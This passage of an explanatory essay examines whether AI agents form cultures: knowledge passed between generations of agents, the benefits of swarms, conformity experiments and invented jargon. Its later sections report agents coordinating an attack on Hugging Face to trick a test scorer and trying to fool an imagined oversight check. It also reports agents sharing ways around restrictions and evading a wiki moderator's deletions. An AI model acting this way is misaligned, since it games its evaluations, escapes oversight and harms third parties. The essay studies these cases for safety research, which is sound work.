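Liu is also right that copied skill and shared knowledge behave differently. In the copying version, the correlation between an agent's standing in its generation and its parent's was about 1.0. Using genealogical records, Liu found correlations of about 0.39 among European nobles and 0.05 between mathematicians and their doctoral advisers. The correlation among agents fell into this human range when knowledge passed mainly through the shared store. Copying kept each skill within one line of descent, while any newcomer could read the store. Liu cautions that such patterns can have several causes. The parallel with real AI is also loose, because a developer can copy its best model for everyone at once.

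The objection applies less to today's agents than one might expect, because a copy of a model has everything the model learned in training but nothing an agent picked up later on a job. In that respect, the end of a job is closer to Liu's loss version than to the copying version. A developer could save the agent's whole working history and give it to a successor, but that has its own drawbacks.

### What agents leave for one another

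Liu argues that newcomers are a source of originality because they have to start over, and that a successor that inherits everything loses this advantage. Developers have run into a version of this problem with coding agents. According to *SwarmResearch* (2026), an agent that works alone tends to build up a long conversation history and keep refining a few broad approaches.

In the system that *SwarmResearch* describes, new agents therefore inherit less. They receive their predecessors' code and a short file in which each predecessor summarised its approach and results. Only agents assigned to optimise an existing solution also receive their direct parent's conversation history. No new agent directly sees the work of other lines of descent. A supervising agent reads summaries of every attempt, decides which earlier versions to continue from, and passes on selected information. This arrangement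 guards against the premature agreement that Henrich and Muthukrishna illustrate with the electric car.

Memory files are the simplest way to keep knowledge outside a model. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave groups of three agents a shared store of text that gradually decayed. The agents remembered nothing from one turn to the next, so they could preserve text only by repeatedly reading and rewriting it. They developed ways of managing the store and maintained coherent stories that changed over time. The experiment shows that a group can maintain a tradition even when its members have no memory of their own between turns. But a story can last without improving, and the agents had no task that would show whether they had learned anything useful.

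Shared code has an advantage over notes because an agent can run it to see whether it works. A skill library, a collection of programs or instructions for particular tasks, extends this advantage to many kinds of work. An agent can use a program from the library without understanding why it works, much as a Tukanoan cook can make manioc safe without knowing about cyanide. It can also inherit a fault without noticing, if nobody has tested the program under the conditions where it fails.

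Developers can also retrain a model on what agents have produced. This changes the model's weights, so every copy of the new model has the knowledge without looking it up. Retraining differs from copying weights because the new model learns from what others produced, just as it learns from human writing in pretraining. It can therefore pass on culture, but the effect is harder to isolate, because researchers would need to train a second model for equally long on other material and compare the two. Patel says that in many cases developers already "distil" models, training one on the output of another.

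A false belief is much harder to find and remove from a retrained model's weights than from a memory file. Liu also cites research showing that models can deteriorate when developers repeatedly train them on text generated by earlier models. Checking the training material first should help in fields where quick and reliable checks exist.

### From simulated worlds to real research

These simulated worlds are a poor guide to real research. Much of what the mortal agents in *TerraLingua* could learn was where to find food, and that information goes out of date quickly, unlike a correct proof. Liu's agents had little need of a record because they could often rediscover a skill within one lifetime, which no physicist could do with all of physics. Agents might therefore gain much more from inherited knowledge in real research than they did in these experiments, but they would also face problems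 that the simulations leave out, such as slow experiments and findings that look convincing but are wrong.

*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) reports on AI agents that studied fractional Chern insulators, materials in which electrons can act together as if they carried fractions of a charge. The agents looked for ways to widen the energy gap that keeps this state stable. Agents working as a swarm outperformed isolated agents with the same instructions, quota and tools. The researchers attribute this to the swarm searching more widely, combining ideas, and building on its members' earlier findings.

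A wider search comes from having more agents, so only the other two reasons involve culture. The isolated agents' results also varied greatly. Of the 16 agents, two in each of eight campaigns, 14 scored below 4, where the minimum score of 1.00 meant no strong result. In one campaign, one agent found nothing and the other reached 11.52. Luck affected the results so much that two isolated agents per campaign are too few to show what isolated search could have achieved.

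Research also needs a way to decide which findings to keep. *A Society of Researchers* warns that swarms of agents without institutions duplicate work, and that too many agents tend to pursue the same idea. It proposes giving agents a shared memory, peer review, reputations and grants, while a human sets the general topics. This design has no results yet, but it addresses a weakness that better note-taking alone would not fix, because without review a larger record may only give later agents more errors to read.

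A 62-page proof in OpenAI's October release of mathematics may be a real case of accumulation, because it rests on two other unconfirmed results from the same release. If all three are correct, AI has built new knowledge on knowledge that AI produced. But if nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, as OpenAI said, it is unclear how the two earlier results reached the agent that used them. Researchers could test how much those results helped by giving the same model the same problem many times, with and without them, and comparing how often it finds a proof.

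## Does a society of agents add as much as a better model?

Like Karpathy, Noam Brown thought in 2025 that AI models lacked a culture. Brown, who leads OpenAI's research on agents that work together, compared the AI systems of the time to cavemen in a June interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. According to Summify's machine-generated summary, he argued that thousands of years of cooperation and competition had amplified human intelligence, and that AI could become far more capable by building a "civilization" of its own.

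Brown was applying the cultural account of human success to machines. If the comparison is right, connecting many copies of a model might add as much as replacing it with a better one. Developers can test this because they can change the model and the number of agents separately, which nobody could do with humans and apes.

Earlier attempts to make agents cooperate had not worked very well. Brown thought researchers had relied on methods that needed too much human guidance. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to reach goals together. Brown called this very difficult. Earlier models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI's agents can now decide how to divide their work, as hundreds of them did without prompting when they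 attacked Hugging Face.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a swarm of agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In the solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches until it is long and thin. Its core shrinks and speeds up, while its energy remains finite.

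The proof is probably correct, but its status is not fully settled. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treated the question as resolved, though "not without controversy". Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* was more cautious, and described a dispute over credit with two human researchers who had been working on related questions. Anders Hansen's team also found a mismatch between the Lean code and the written paper, which leaves some doubt.

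OpenAI started the project on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. It assigned all the open problems and a few other questions to agents running an unreleased model. The agents worked in groups and could message others in their group. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it.

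One group of nearly 100 agents solved a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later it used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on in new prompts. A group of about 10,000 agents given such prompts found the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

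Brown thinks most of the credit belongs to the model rather than the swarm. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said in September, in remarks that Understanding AI quotes. He also said that he had no evidence the problem needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tested this because running thousands of agents is so expensive. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems in 88 hours* says the computing probably cost millions of dollars.

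Brown's opinion carries some weight because he leads research on multi-agent AI and has no obvious reason to play it down. OpenAI's October release also supports him, since the company said that nearly all of those papers came from one agent working alone. The swarm's message traffic is another hint. While solving Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. That is around 48,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, for every message, so the agents seem to have done most of their thinking alone.

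Still, his 10 per cent is a judgement, not a measurement. OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent doing a comparable amount of work, or with 10,000 agents running an older model. It also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. Besides the original model, at least three things may have helped produce the proof: the number of agents, the ideas OpenAI passed between groups, and the further training. Nobody can tell from this one success how much each contributed.

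### What teams add in controlled tests

Anthropic varied the number of agents more systematically in tests for its *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and risks of its model Claude Opus 5.5. According to Understanding AI, performance improved most between one agent and ten, and much less beyond that. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. In these tests, going beyond ten agents mainly produced the same result sooner.

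However, a paper released on 17 September 2026 by researchers at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley found that teams scored higher on certain benchmarks than individual agents that had plenty of time and resources. The researchers tested several kinds of team, and only a team ever finished one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. Understanding AI warns that these are only a few examples and says it is still an open question whether teams bring new abilities or just greater speed.

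Other comparisons are less favourable to teams. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (Vals AI, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on building software, both alone and in teams, where a lead agent gives parts of the job to other agents and assembles what they return. Each model was tested at two levels of reasoning effort. Across these four comparisons, teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, but the difference in score was statistically significant only for Sol at medium effort. Vals AI concludes that a team can improve results, but that developers should also consider having one agent reason for longer.

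Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela, cited in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), went further and gave single agents and teams equal budgets for thinking. Single agents did better on questions that take several linked steps to answer (multi-hop reasoning). This may be consistent with the Microsoft and Berkeley results. A short chain of reasoning is hard to divide because each step depends on the one before, and an agent that hands over its work may leave out something the next one needs. A long project has more parts that agents can work on separately.

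A single agent also has a weakness on long projects. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) examines how Claude Opus 4.6 divided its effort between duties such as planning, acting and checking. A single agent keeps the history of all these duties in one growing record, which may make earlier decisions or evidence harder to find. Separate agents can each keep a shorter record. If this explains much of the advantage of teams, then teams partly make up for a limitation of the model, and their advantage could shrink as models get better at handling long histories.

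Few published results allow a direct comparison between adding agents and improving the model. One such comparison uses BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Anthropic reported a score of about 84 per cent for a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent and 87 per cent for a team. CodingFleet's blog comparison *The Two Titans of May 2026* lists 84.3 per cent for a single agent using the later Opus 4.8 and 88.5 per cent for a team.

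| | One agent | Team | Gain from the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.73% | 86.57% | 2.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 points |
| Gain from the newer model | 0.6 points | 1.9 points | |

Here, using a team helped more than switching to the newer model. But web searching is unusually easy to divide among agents, and the teams probably used more computing power. Both models also scored fairly close to the maximum, so a better model could not improve the score much. By contrast, running ten copies of a model will help little on a problem that requires an idea the model almost never produces.

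### How much are 10,000 agents worth?

Economists have long studied a similar problem with human workers. Adding people usually gets a job done sooner, but it takes more hours of work in total, because people duplicate one another's efforts or have to wait for one another. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, has applied this idea to swarms. If *N* agents work on a task, their effective effort, compared with that of one agent, is

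*N*^λ

where λ (lambda) measures how well the work divides. Economists call it the "stepping on toes" parameter. When λ is 1, ten agents do exactly ten times as much useful work as one. When it is 0, the other nine add nothing. Understanding AI reports that Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which he says is much like economists' estimates for human teams.

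| Number of agents | Effective effort if λ = 0.5 | Effective effort if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 630 |

On these figures, 10,000 agents do as much useful work as 100 to 630 agents would if none of their work were lost to duplication and coordination. That is a loss of at least 93 per cent. The swarm may still be worth paying for if speed matters. If OpenAI's 10,000 agents had all worked for the full 88 hours, and Ord's estimate applied to them, one agent would have needed between one and six years to do the same amount of useful work. That would fit Brown's remark about credit, if he meant that a single copy of the model would have found the proof eventually.

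The formula also lets us compare the number of agents with their quality. Suppose that a new model does ten times as much useful work per hour as the old one. A single copy of it would match 100 copies of the old model if λ is 0.5, or 27 if λ is 0.7. A developer can also replace every agent in the swarm with the new model, which would make the whole swarm ten times as productive. Running ten times as many copies of the old model would make it only three to five times as productive.

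That comparison treats ability as an amount of work, which is only partly true. A better model may solve a problem that the old one could never solve, however long it ran, and then no number of copies of the old model is equivalent. A team may also finish a project that would overwhelm any single agent, as in the Microsoft and Berkeley experiment. The formula works best for tasks that both the better model and the team could eventually finish.

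λ may also not stay the same as a swarm grows. If it did, going from 10 agents to 100 would increase effective effort by the same factor as going from one to ten, but Anthropic found much smaller gains beyond ten. This may be partly because the same increase in effort raises a high score less than a low one. Larger teams may also waste a greater share of their work, in which case even the figure of 100 for 10,000 agents would be too high. But λ may rise as developers get better at training models to cooperate, which they have only recently begun to do.

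### Speeding up AI research

The speed of a swarm could matter most in AI research. Agents that find a better way to train models make the next model more capable, though not themselves. Understanding AI points out that speed can turn into capability in this way. It also notes that AI research resembles the long tasks with checkable progress on which Microsoft and Berkeley's teams did best, so research swarms might do better than Ord's range suggests.

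Brown doesn't expect a hundredfold speedup of AI research any time soon, though he doesn't rule out a threefold one. If the gain came only from adding agents, tripling their effective effort would take five to nine times as many. A hundredfold increase would take 720 to 10,000 times as many.

Agents also have to wait for experiments. If a third of a project's time goes to training runs that nobody can shorten or run side by side, the project can finish at most three times as fast, even if agents do all the other work instantly. When experiments can run in parallel, running more of them at once would help, but agents and experiments need the same kind of chips, so a company that adds more agents may have less computing power for testing their ideas.

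Ord's range for λ leaves open whether AI research could speed itself up. Suppose agents do all the research, and each time they double the efficiency of AI software, a company can run twice as many agents on the same chips. Doubling the number of agents multiplies their effective effort by 1.4 to 1.6, so the next doubling in efficiency will arrive sooner than the last only if it takes less than 1.4 to 1.6 times as much work. If ideas get harder to find faster than that, progress will slow even though the number of agents keeps growing. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* describes this possibility, in which rising complexity or fundamental limits flatten progress. Better models would make a speedup more likely, because each agent would also do more.

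Anthropic's figures suggest that the effect was still modest in September 2026. The company says Opus 5.5 is far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. This evidence covers everything AI does for the company's research, so it does not test swarms in particular. But if large numbers of agents could already speed up research many times over, a leading developer would probably have noticed.

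### Numbers are not generations

Most of these results measure how well agents divide up one task. Cultural evolution depends on what later learners inherit from earlier ones, so the results don't show that culture adds little to AI. In Brown's own comparison, 10,000 cavemen given four days to invent the steam engine would have failed, and we would have learned nothing from that about the value of civilisation. Their descendants needed thousands of years of accumulated knowledge to invent it.

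A swarm of copies also lacks the variety of a human collective brain. OpenAI encouraged its groups to explore different approaches, which should help, but that can't give copies of one model the varied experience of 10,000 people. A low λ may be partly due to this lack of variety.

A high λ would not prove that culture matters, either. If 10,000 agents split up a list of possible passwords and each tried its own part, they would find the right one almost 10,000 times as fast as one agent, and λ would be close to 1. But none of them would have learned anything from another, and they would be no better at guessing the next password.

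Some knowledge accumulated during the Navier–Stokes project, although its 10,000 agents attracted most of the attention. About 100 agents solved the Euler problem, and OpenAI's researchers decided to pass the solution on to agents working on a harder problem. Codex also selected ideas from the different groups, so people and software together did some of the selecting that happens in a human culture. If the later agents would have failed without the Euler proof, inherited knowledge was essential, even if the number of agents mattered little. OpenAI has not reported what happened to agents that tried the harder problem without the proof.

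An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would choose, say, 200 problems from one area of mathematics, where a solution to one might help with others, and divide them at random into ten rounds of 20. Agents running the same model would work under four arrangements, with the same total computing budget in each:

| | Nothing kept from earlier rounds | Agents inherit a record of earlier rounds |
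|---|---|---|
| Agents work separately | Only extra attempts can help | Inheritance can help |
| Agents exchange messages during a round | Cooperation can help | Both can help |

The benefit of cooperation should appear in the first round and stay roughly the same. Inheritance can't help in the first round, because there is no record yet, but its benefit should grow if the agents are accumulating useful knowledge. Some agents should receive an equally long record from an unrelated field, in case extra text of any kind changes how they work. The researchers would also need to repeat the whole series many times, because luck affects which problems agents solve.

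Repeating the experiment with a better model would allow a direct comparison between the gain from shared notes and the gain from a better model. If the older model with ten rounds of notes solved as many problems as the newer model without them, the notes would add as much as one model upgrade. The researchers could then give the older agents' notes to the newer model. If the notes made no difference, the newer model would not need the inherited knowledge, as defenders of the argument from raw capability would expect. If the newer model gained more from the notes than the older one had, culture would become more valuable as models improved.

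## Do norms and beliefs spread among AI agents, and is that a safety problem?

Even if notes from earlier agents never made a later agent more capable, they could change what it will and won't do. Developers mostly test a model's safety in isolation, by giving it questions and tasks. Once in use, the model may work among hundreds of other agents and read what they write. If it picks up their habits or mistakes, these tests will be a poor guide to its behaviour.

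So cultural evolution could matter for AI safety before 2030 even if a better model always outperformed a larger society of agents. The argument that culture changes too slowly doesn't apply here either, because new conventions appeared and spread within hours on the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in July 2026.

### How a habit passes from one agent to another

Norms and beliefs spread among AI agents most directly through messages. An agent reads what another has written, then repeats a phrase, accepts a claim or follows an instruction. In a busy group no agent can read everything, so selection favours messages that catch an agent's attention, seem useful for its task, or repeat what many others are saying, even when those messages are false.

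Shared files can also reach agents that start work after the writer has stopped. Selection then depends on which files agents can find, which they reuse and which nobody deletes. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, an experiment in which agents leave handoff notes and lessons for future versions of themselves. If one agent records something it has made up, others may base their decisions on it. Deleting a file doesn't always end its influence. The Russian news outlet The Insider reports that researchers linked more than 15,000 edits on a German-language wiki to OpenAI's agents, which were exchanging ways around restrictions. When a moderator began deleting the pages, the agents made backups and told one another where to continue.

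Developers can also train a model on other models' outputs. Selection then depends on which outputs the developers keep, usually the ones that score well. A bad habit can spread to the new model if it raises the score or tends to accompany good answers. It will then affect even copies of the new model that never interact with another agent, and deleting the messages or files won't remove it.

### Agreeing on a letter

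*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models would settle on a convention that nobody had chosen for them. The researchers repeatedly paired two agents at random from a group of 24 and had each pick a letter from the same list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent was shown its own last five games but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

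With each of the four models tested, the whole group ended up using a single letter. With three of the models, this happened within about 15 rounds, and groups of 200 took about as long as groups of 24. The agreement is not very surprising, since the agents earned points for matching.

It is more surprising that M won. When agents could choose only between Q and M, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8 per cent of the time in its first game, which is consistent with no preference, and 56.3 per cent by the third. The increase came partly from how agents reacted to two failed games in a row. Agents that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Once M had a small lead, agents met it more often in successful games, and the lead grew.

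Andrea Baronchelli, the senior author, told his university, City St George's, that such biases are a blind spot for safety research that looks at single models. The usual tests do miss them, because they give a model no history. But a tester could have found this bias in a single agent by showing it every possible sequence of early games and comparing its responses. Tests of individual agents may therefore predict some surprising group behaviour, if they include the situations a group would create.

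Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn conventions by adding agents that always played one letter to groups that had long agreed on the other. The share of such agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. In a group of 48, 2 per cent is a single agent. Llama 3.1 groups that began with the less favoured letter switched without any added agents. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. The models are now old, so their exact thresholds are weak evidence about current ones, but the wide range suggests that developers can't assume any one figure is safe.

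### Following the majority

It would be more worrying if agents gave up opinions the way they gave up letters, which don't matter to anyone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", or "cats" and "dogs". They gave each of 50 copies of a model one side of a pair. Then they repeatedly picked a copy at random, showed it what all the others supported and asked which side it wanted to support, with no points for agreeing.

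Let *m* be the lead of opinion A, which runs from −1 when everyone supports B to +1 when everyone supports A. For almost all the models and opinions, the chance that an agent chose A closely followed

½ × (1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)])

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1, β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and *h* measures how much it favours A regardless of what others think.

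Suppose that β is 2 and *h* is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent will choose A 69 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent of the group supports B, it will choose A only 6 per cent of the time. A group that starts with a large majority for B will therefore tend to keep it, with about 94 per cent supporting B, although the same group would move towards A from an even split. If the preference for A were strong enough that agents in an evenly divided group chose it more than 74 per cent of the time, the majority for B would collapse.

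De Marzo and colleagues found that groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent with a Gemini model and about 30 per cent with a small version of GPT-5. They also added stubborn agents that never changed sides, and later removed them. On a question about gender and biological sex, 35 stubborn agents moved a group of 50 Gemma agents to the other side, and the group stayed there after the stubborn agents had gone. On energy, the group went back to supporting renewables even after 225 stubborn agents had been added and removed.

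The agents in these groups remembered nothing between turns, so the opinion lasted only because each agent saw what the others currently supported. An agent from a converted group would give its usual answer if questioned alone. That is a serious problem for a safety test that questions agents one at a time, but it also means the group had not changed the model's values in any lasting way.

De Marzo and colleagues call these groups "misaligned", but they mean only that a group supports the side it would have rejected if it had started evenly split. For example, a group that would normally prefer cats but gets stuck on dogs is misaligned. Wrong answers to factual questions are better evidence of a safety problem. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) describes follow-up research in which models did very well on a simple visual test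 when alone but gave wrong answers under group pressure. He adds that the same pressure may lead models to adopt unsafe values.

The opinion experiment also made conformity unusually easy. The agents saw no arguments, didn't know what they had previously supported, had little or no chance to reason and could reply only with an opinion. They might reasonably have taken the list as a hint about what the experimenter wanted. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines conformity more strictly, as giving the majority more weight than an agent's private evidence justifies. The agents in the opinion experiment had no private evidence, so the experiment can't show how readily they would have ignored such evidence.

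Following a majority can also be sensible, as long as its members formed their views separately. If nine agents are each right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right about 90 per cent of the time. Nine copies that all make the same mistakes will vote unanimously but still be right only 70 per cent of the time. An agent that follows the majority may have no way of knowing whether the others' views are independent.

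It is unclear how far these findings apply to much larger groups. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) reports that for most models the majority's influence eventually weakens as the group grows. The energy example suggests that carefully training individual models still helps, because a strong enough preference can withstand a large majority.

### Cold hands and honest ledgers

In a May 2026 study, Emergence, an AI company in New York, let agents live together in five simulated worlds for up to 15 days. Fortune (2026) reports that a world of Claude agents became a stable democracy with no crime, while a world of Grok agents recorded 183 crimes and died out within four days. In a world with a mix of models, Claude agents committed intimidation and theft, according to Verdict.

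They may have learned this from the other agents. They may also have been defending themselves or retaliating, which they had no reason to do in a world without crime. Either way, the Claude-only world was a bad guide to how Claude would behave in a mixed one. But one mixed world is very little evidence, and its agents might have behaved differently in a second run.

Emergence's September study looked at language among agents in eight worlds. Each world began with ten agents, and most ran for 16 days. Seven of the worlds each used models from a single developer. The agents managed resources, built tools, talked and voted. Nobody asked them to invent expressions, but some did, and others picked them up. Claude agents called independent reviewers "cold hands". In the world that used models from the French company Mistral, a phrase about the ledger remembering who had done what appeared nearly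 5,000 times. It served as a reminder that past actions would affect an agent's reputation.

The Insider, which says it read the whole study, reports that Emergence rated 40 per cent of messages unclear in the Gemini world, 35 per cent in OpenAI's and 30 per cent in Claude's. Emergence had other language models judge whether a technically trained observer could work out the general meaning of each message. The figures are therefore the models' estimates of what people could understand, and the models may have been stricter or more lenient than a human rater.

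Emergence's researchers caution that shared jargon alone is not evidence of deliberate concealment. Doctors and sailors also use expressions that outsiders can't follow. The Euronews headline *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) went well beyond this. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, points out that the agents did not invent an entirely new language, and that Emergence ran each world only once, so nobody knows how often such jargon will appear.

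A single model can develop jargon on its own. Substrate's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes a developer's review of training transcripts in which a model used invented jargon and strange punctuation while reasoning through long tasks. A model may drift into private shorthand during reinforcement learning when nobody rewards it for being clear. To show that a term had spread through a group, researchers would have to find which agent used it first and check that later users had seen it.

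Even innocent jargon makes agents harder to supervise. Satya Nitta, who leads Emergence, says that people may not understand a conversation even if they have a full record of it. ČT24's *AI agenti si při komunikaci tvoří vlastní zkratky, kterým vědci často nerozumí* reports that the longer the agents talked, the less clear their conversations became to people. A supervisor who spot-checks only the first day of a project might therefore overestimate how easy the later conversations are to understand.

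### The message board

The agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity test in July 2026 were meant to work in isolation. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on their shared board in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which was an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

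The main board began when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. Agents named themselves, often after their tasks, and mostly kept those names. Some became coordinators. One gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents it chose often delegated parts of the work. It also appointed recruiters to persuade agents that were running out of computing budget to try experiments that might ruin their own chances. Agents used the words HOLD and VETO to stop others from interfering with shared work, and "owner" for whoever was responsible for it. The system often worked, though one agent announced a risky plan and allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto.

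Later agents inherited several things from earlier ones. About ten hours after the main board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, which it used to avoid repeating work. The new agent called the founder its predecessor and became the coordinator.

Personal mailboxes have the clearest history, which shows variation, transmission and selective retention within two days. The first agent to create one announced it on the board, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and other agents began leaving messages in its mailbox. About eight hours after that, a third agent made a mailbox, and within minutes a fourth inspected it and decided to copy what it called a "new convention".

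The board also spread a false belief. Agents concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers they had got in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the founder passed the belief on to its successor as an established fact, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the imagined check. The board wasn't the only source of the error, since any agent could draw the same conclusion from the paper, but it let a few confident agents organise everyone else's work around that error.

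METR had the agents' written reasoning as well as their messages, which together are much better evidence than the messages alone. But it had to leave most of the analysis to AI systems it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period METR could investigate and could remove confidential information before publication, though METR says almost none of what OpenAI removed was important to its conclusions.

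The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a similar case from a Google DeepMind paper, in which 100 agents worked together on mathematics problems. Some agents took on specialised roles, some cheated, and others began to counter the cheating.

### Is it a culture?

Journalists and researchers disagree about what to call this. Pillay (2026) calls it a culture in *AI Is Developing a Culture of Its Own. That Could Be Dangerous*. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents behaved like a tribe, not a swarm. In a swarm, each member simply reacts to its neighbours, as birds do in a flock. Morris thinks the agents developed shared norms, sacrificed themselves for the group and built institutions that gave it continuity, in the same order as early humans did.

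The comparison with early humans is misleading, because the agents had already learned from human writing how people organise themselves, including through vetoes, project managers, mailboxes and digital signatures. They only had to recognise when these inventions, which took humans thousands of generations, would be useful. Much of the "new" culture on the board was therefore human culture in a new setting.

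Training may explain more. OpenAI trains some of its models to reach goals together, and a habit of helping other agents could easily carry over to a test in which they should work alone. METR notes that, according to OpenAI, the company's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If agents that used a board got better scores, training would have reinforced its use. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so this remains a guess.

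The agents may also have behaved alike because they were copies of one model or a few similar ones. On 6 July, OpenAI wiped an earlier board. Two days later, agents set up two new ones within about six hours, and the founder of the second didn't know about the first. No message could have taught them to do this. METR also saw agents understand very terse messages immediately, perhaps because the writer and the reader were nearly the same. If a thousand copies see the same news and reach the same conclusion, this may look like social pressure even though each copy would have reached that conclusion alone.

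The attack is hard to explain by a single cause. Participation rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent of the agents on the board after one of them confirmed that an approach worked. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it seemed useful and they were inclined to help their peers. The news spread through the board, but the inclination to help may have come from training. These agents were also a biased sample of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Those that found the board had often gone looking for a way to cheat because their tasks were impossible, so the 90 per cent figure is weak evidence of what the rest would have done.

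Baronchelli argues that the conventions helped the agents organise the attack but did not cause it, and that fits the evidence best. The mailboxes are a clear case of culture as researchers use the word, but nobody has shown that the willingness to attack Hugging Face spread in the same way.

### How to find out

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by rerunning a harmless version of the situation. First, they would have many agents work alone, with no board to read. If most of them proposed the same conventions and made the same decisions, the original agents could have done so without learning from one another.

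Other agents would find a board that researchers had written in advance. Some boards would show earlier agents deciding to stay within the task, and others would show them deciding to break the rules. The boards would also use different made-up words for the same instruction. If new agents followed whichever norm they found, the record would be shaping their behaviour. The researchers could then replace the agents one at a time. If the local words and rules outlasted all the original agents and still differed from board to board, the groups would have traditions that the model alone could not explain.

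A developer could test the effect of training by running the same experiment on versions of the model saved before and after it learned to work with other agents. Outside researchers rarely have access to such versions. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

What developers should do about bad norms depends on the cause. If the norms come from the record, developers can limit what agents read or clear the record regularly. If they come from training, clearing the record will only delay the problem, as OpenAI found when its agents built new boards within two days. If copies of a model simply think alike, a copy used to check another will miss the mistakes they share, so developers should use a different model as the checker.

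Developers can test groups of agents before this question is answered. They can start a group with a majority in favour of something unsafe, add a few agents that never change their position, or mix in another company's models, and then check whether the agents still behave as they did alone. They can also give a single agent a long, invented history of other agents' messages, which takes much less compute and would catch problems like the hidden preference for the letter M.

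Testing single agents can't entirely replace testing groups, because nobody can predict every message a real group will produce. Baronchelli and his colleagues found that changing the number of agents could strengthen, create or reverse a preference, so a safe result with ten agents doesn't guarantee one with a thousand. Tests at that scale are expensive to run and analyse. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing just to analyse what the agents in the July incident had written.

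## Is AI already changing how human culture evolves?

The jargon that agents invent on a message board mostly stays among agents. But hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, and people pick up words and ideas from whoever they talk to. If AI is already changing human culture this way, it is hard to argue that cultural evolution is too slow to matter before 2030. The change might still be trivial, since every new medium slightly changes how people talk, and few of those changes would affect a decision about AI.

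### Where machines come in

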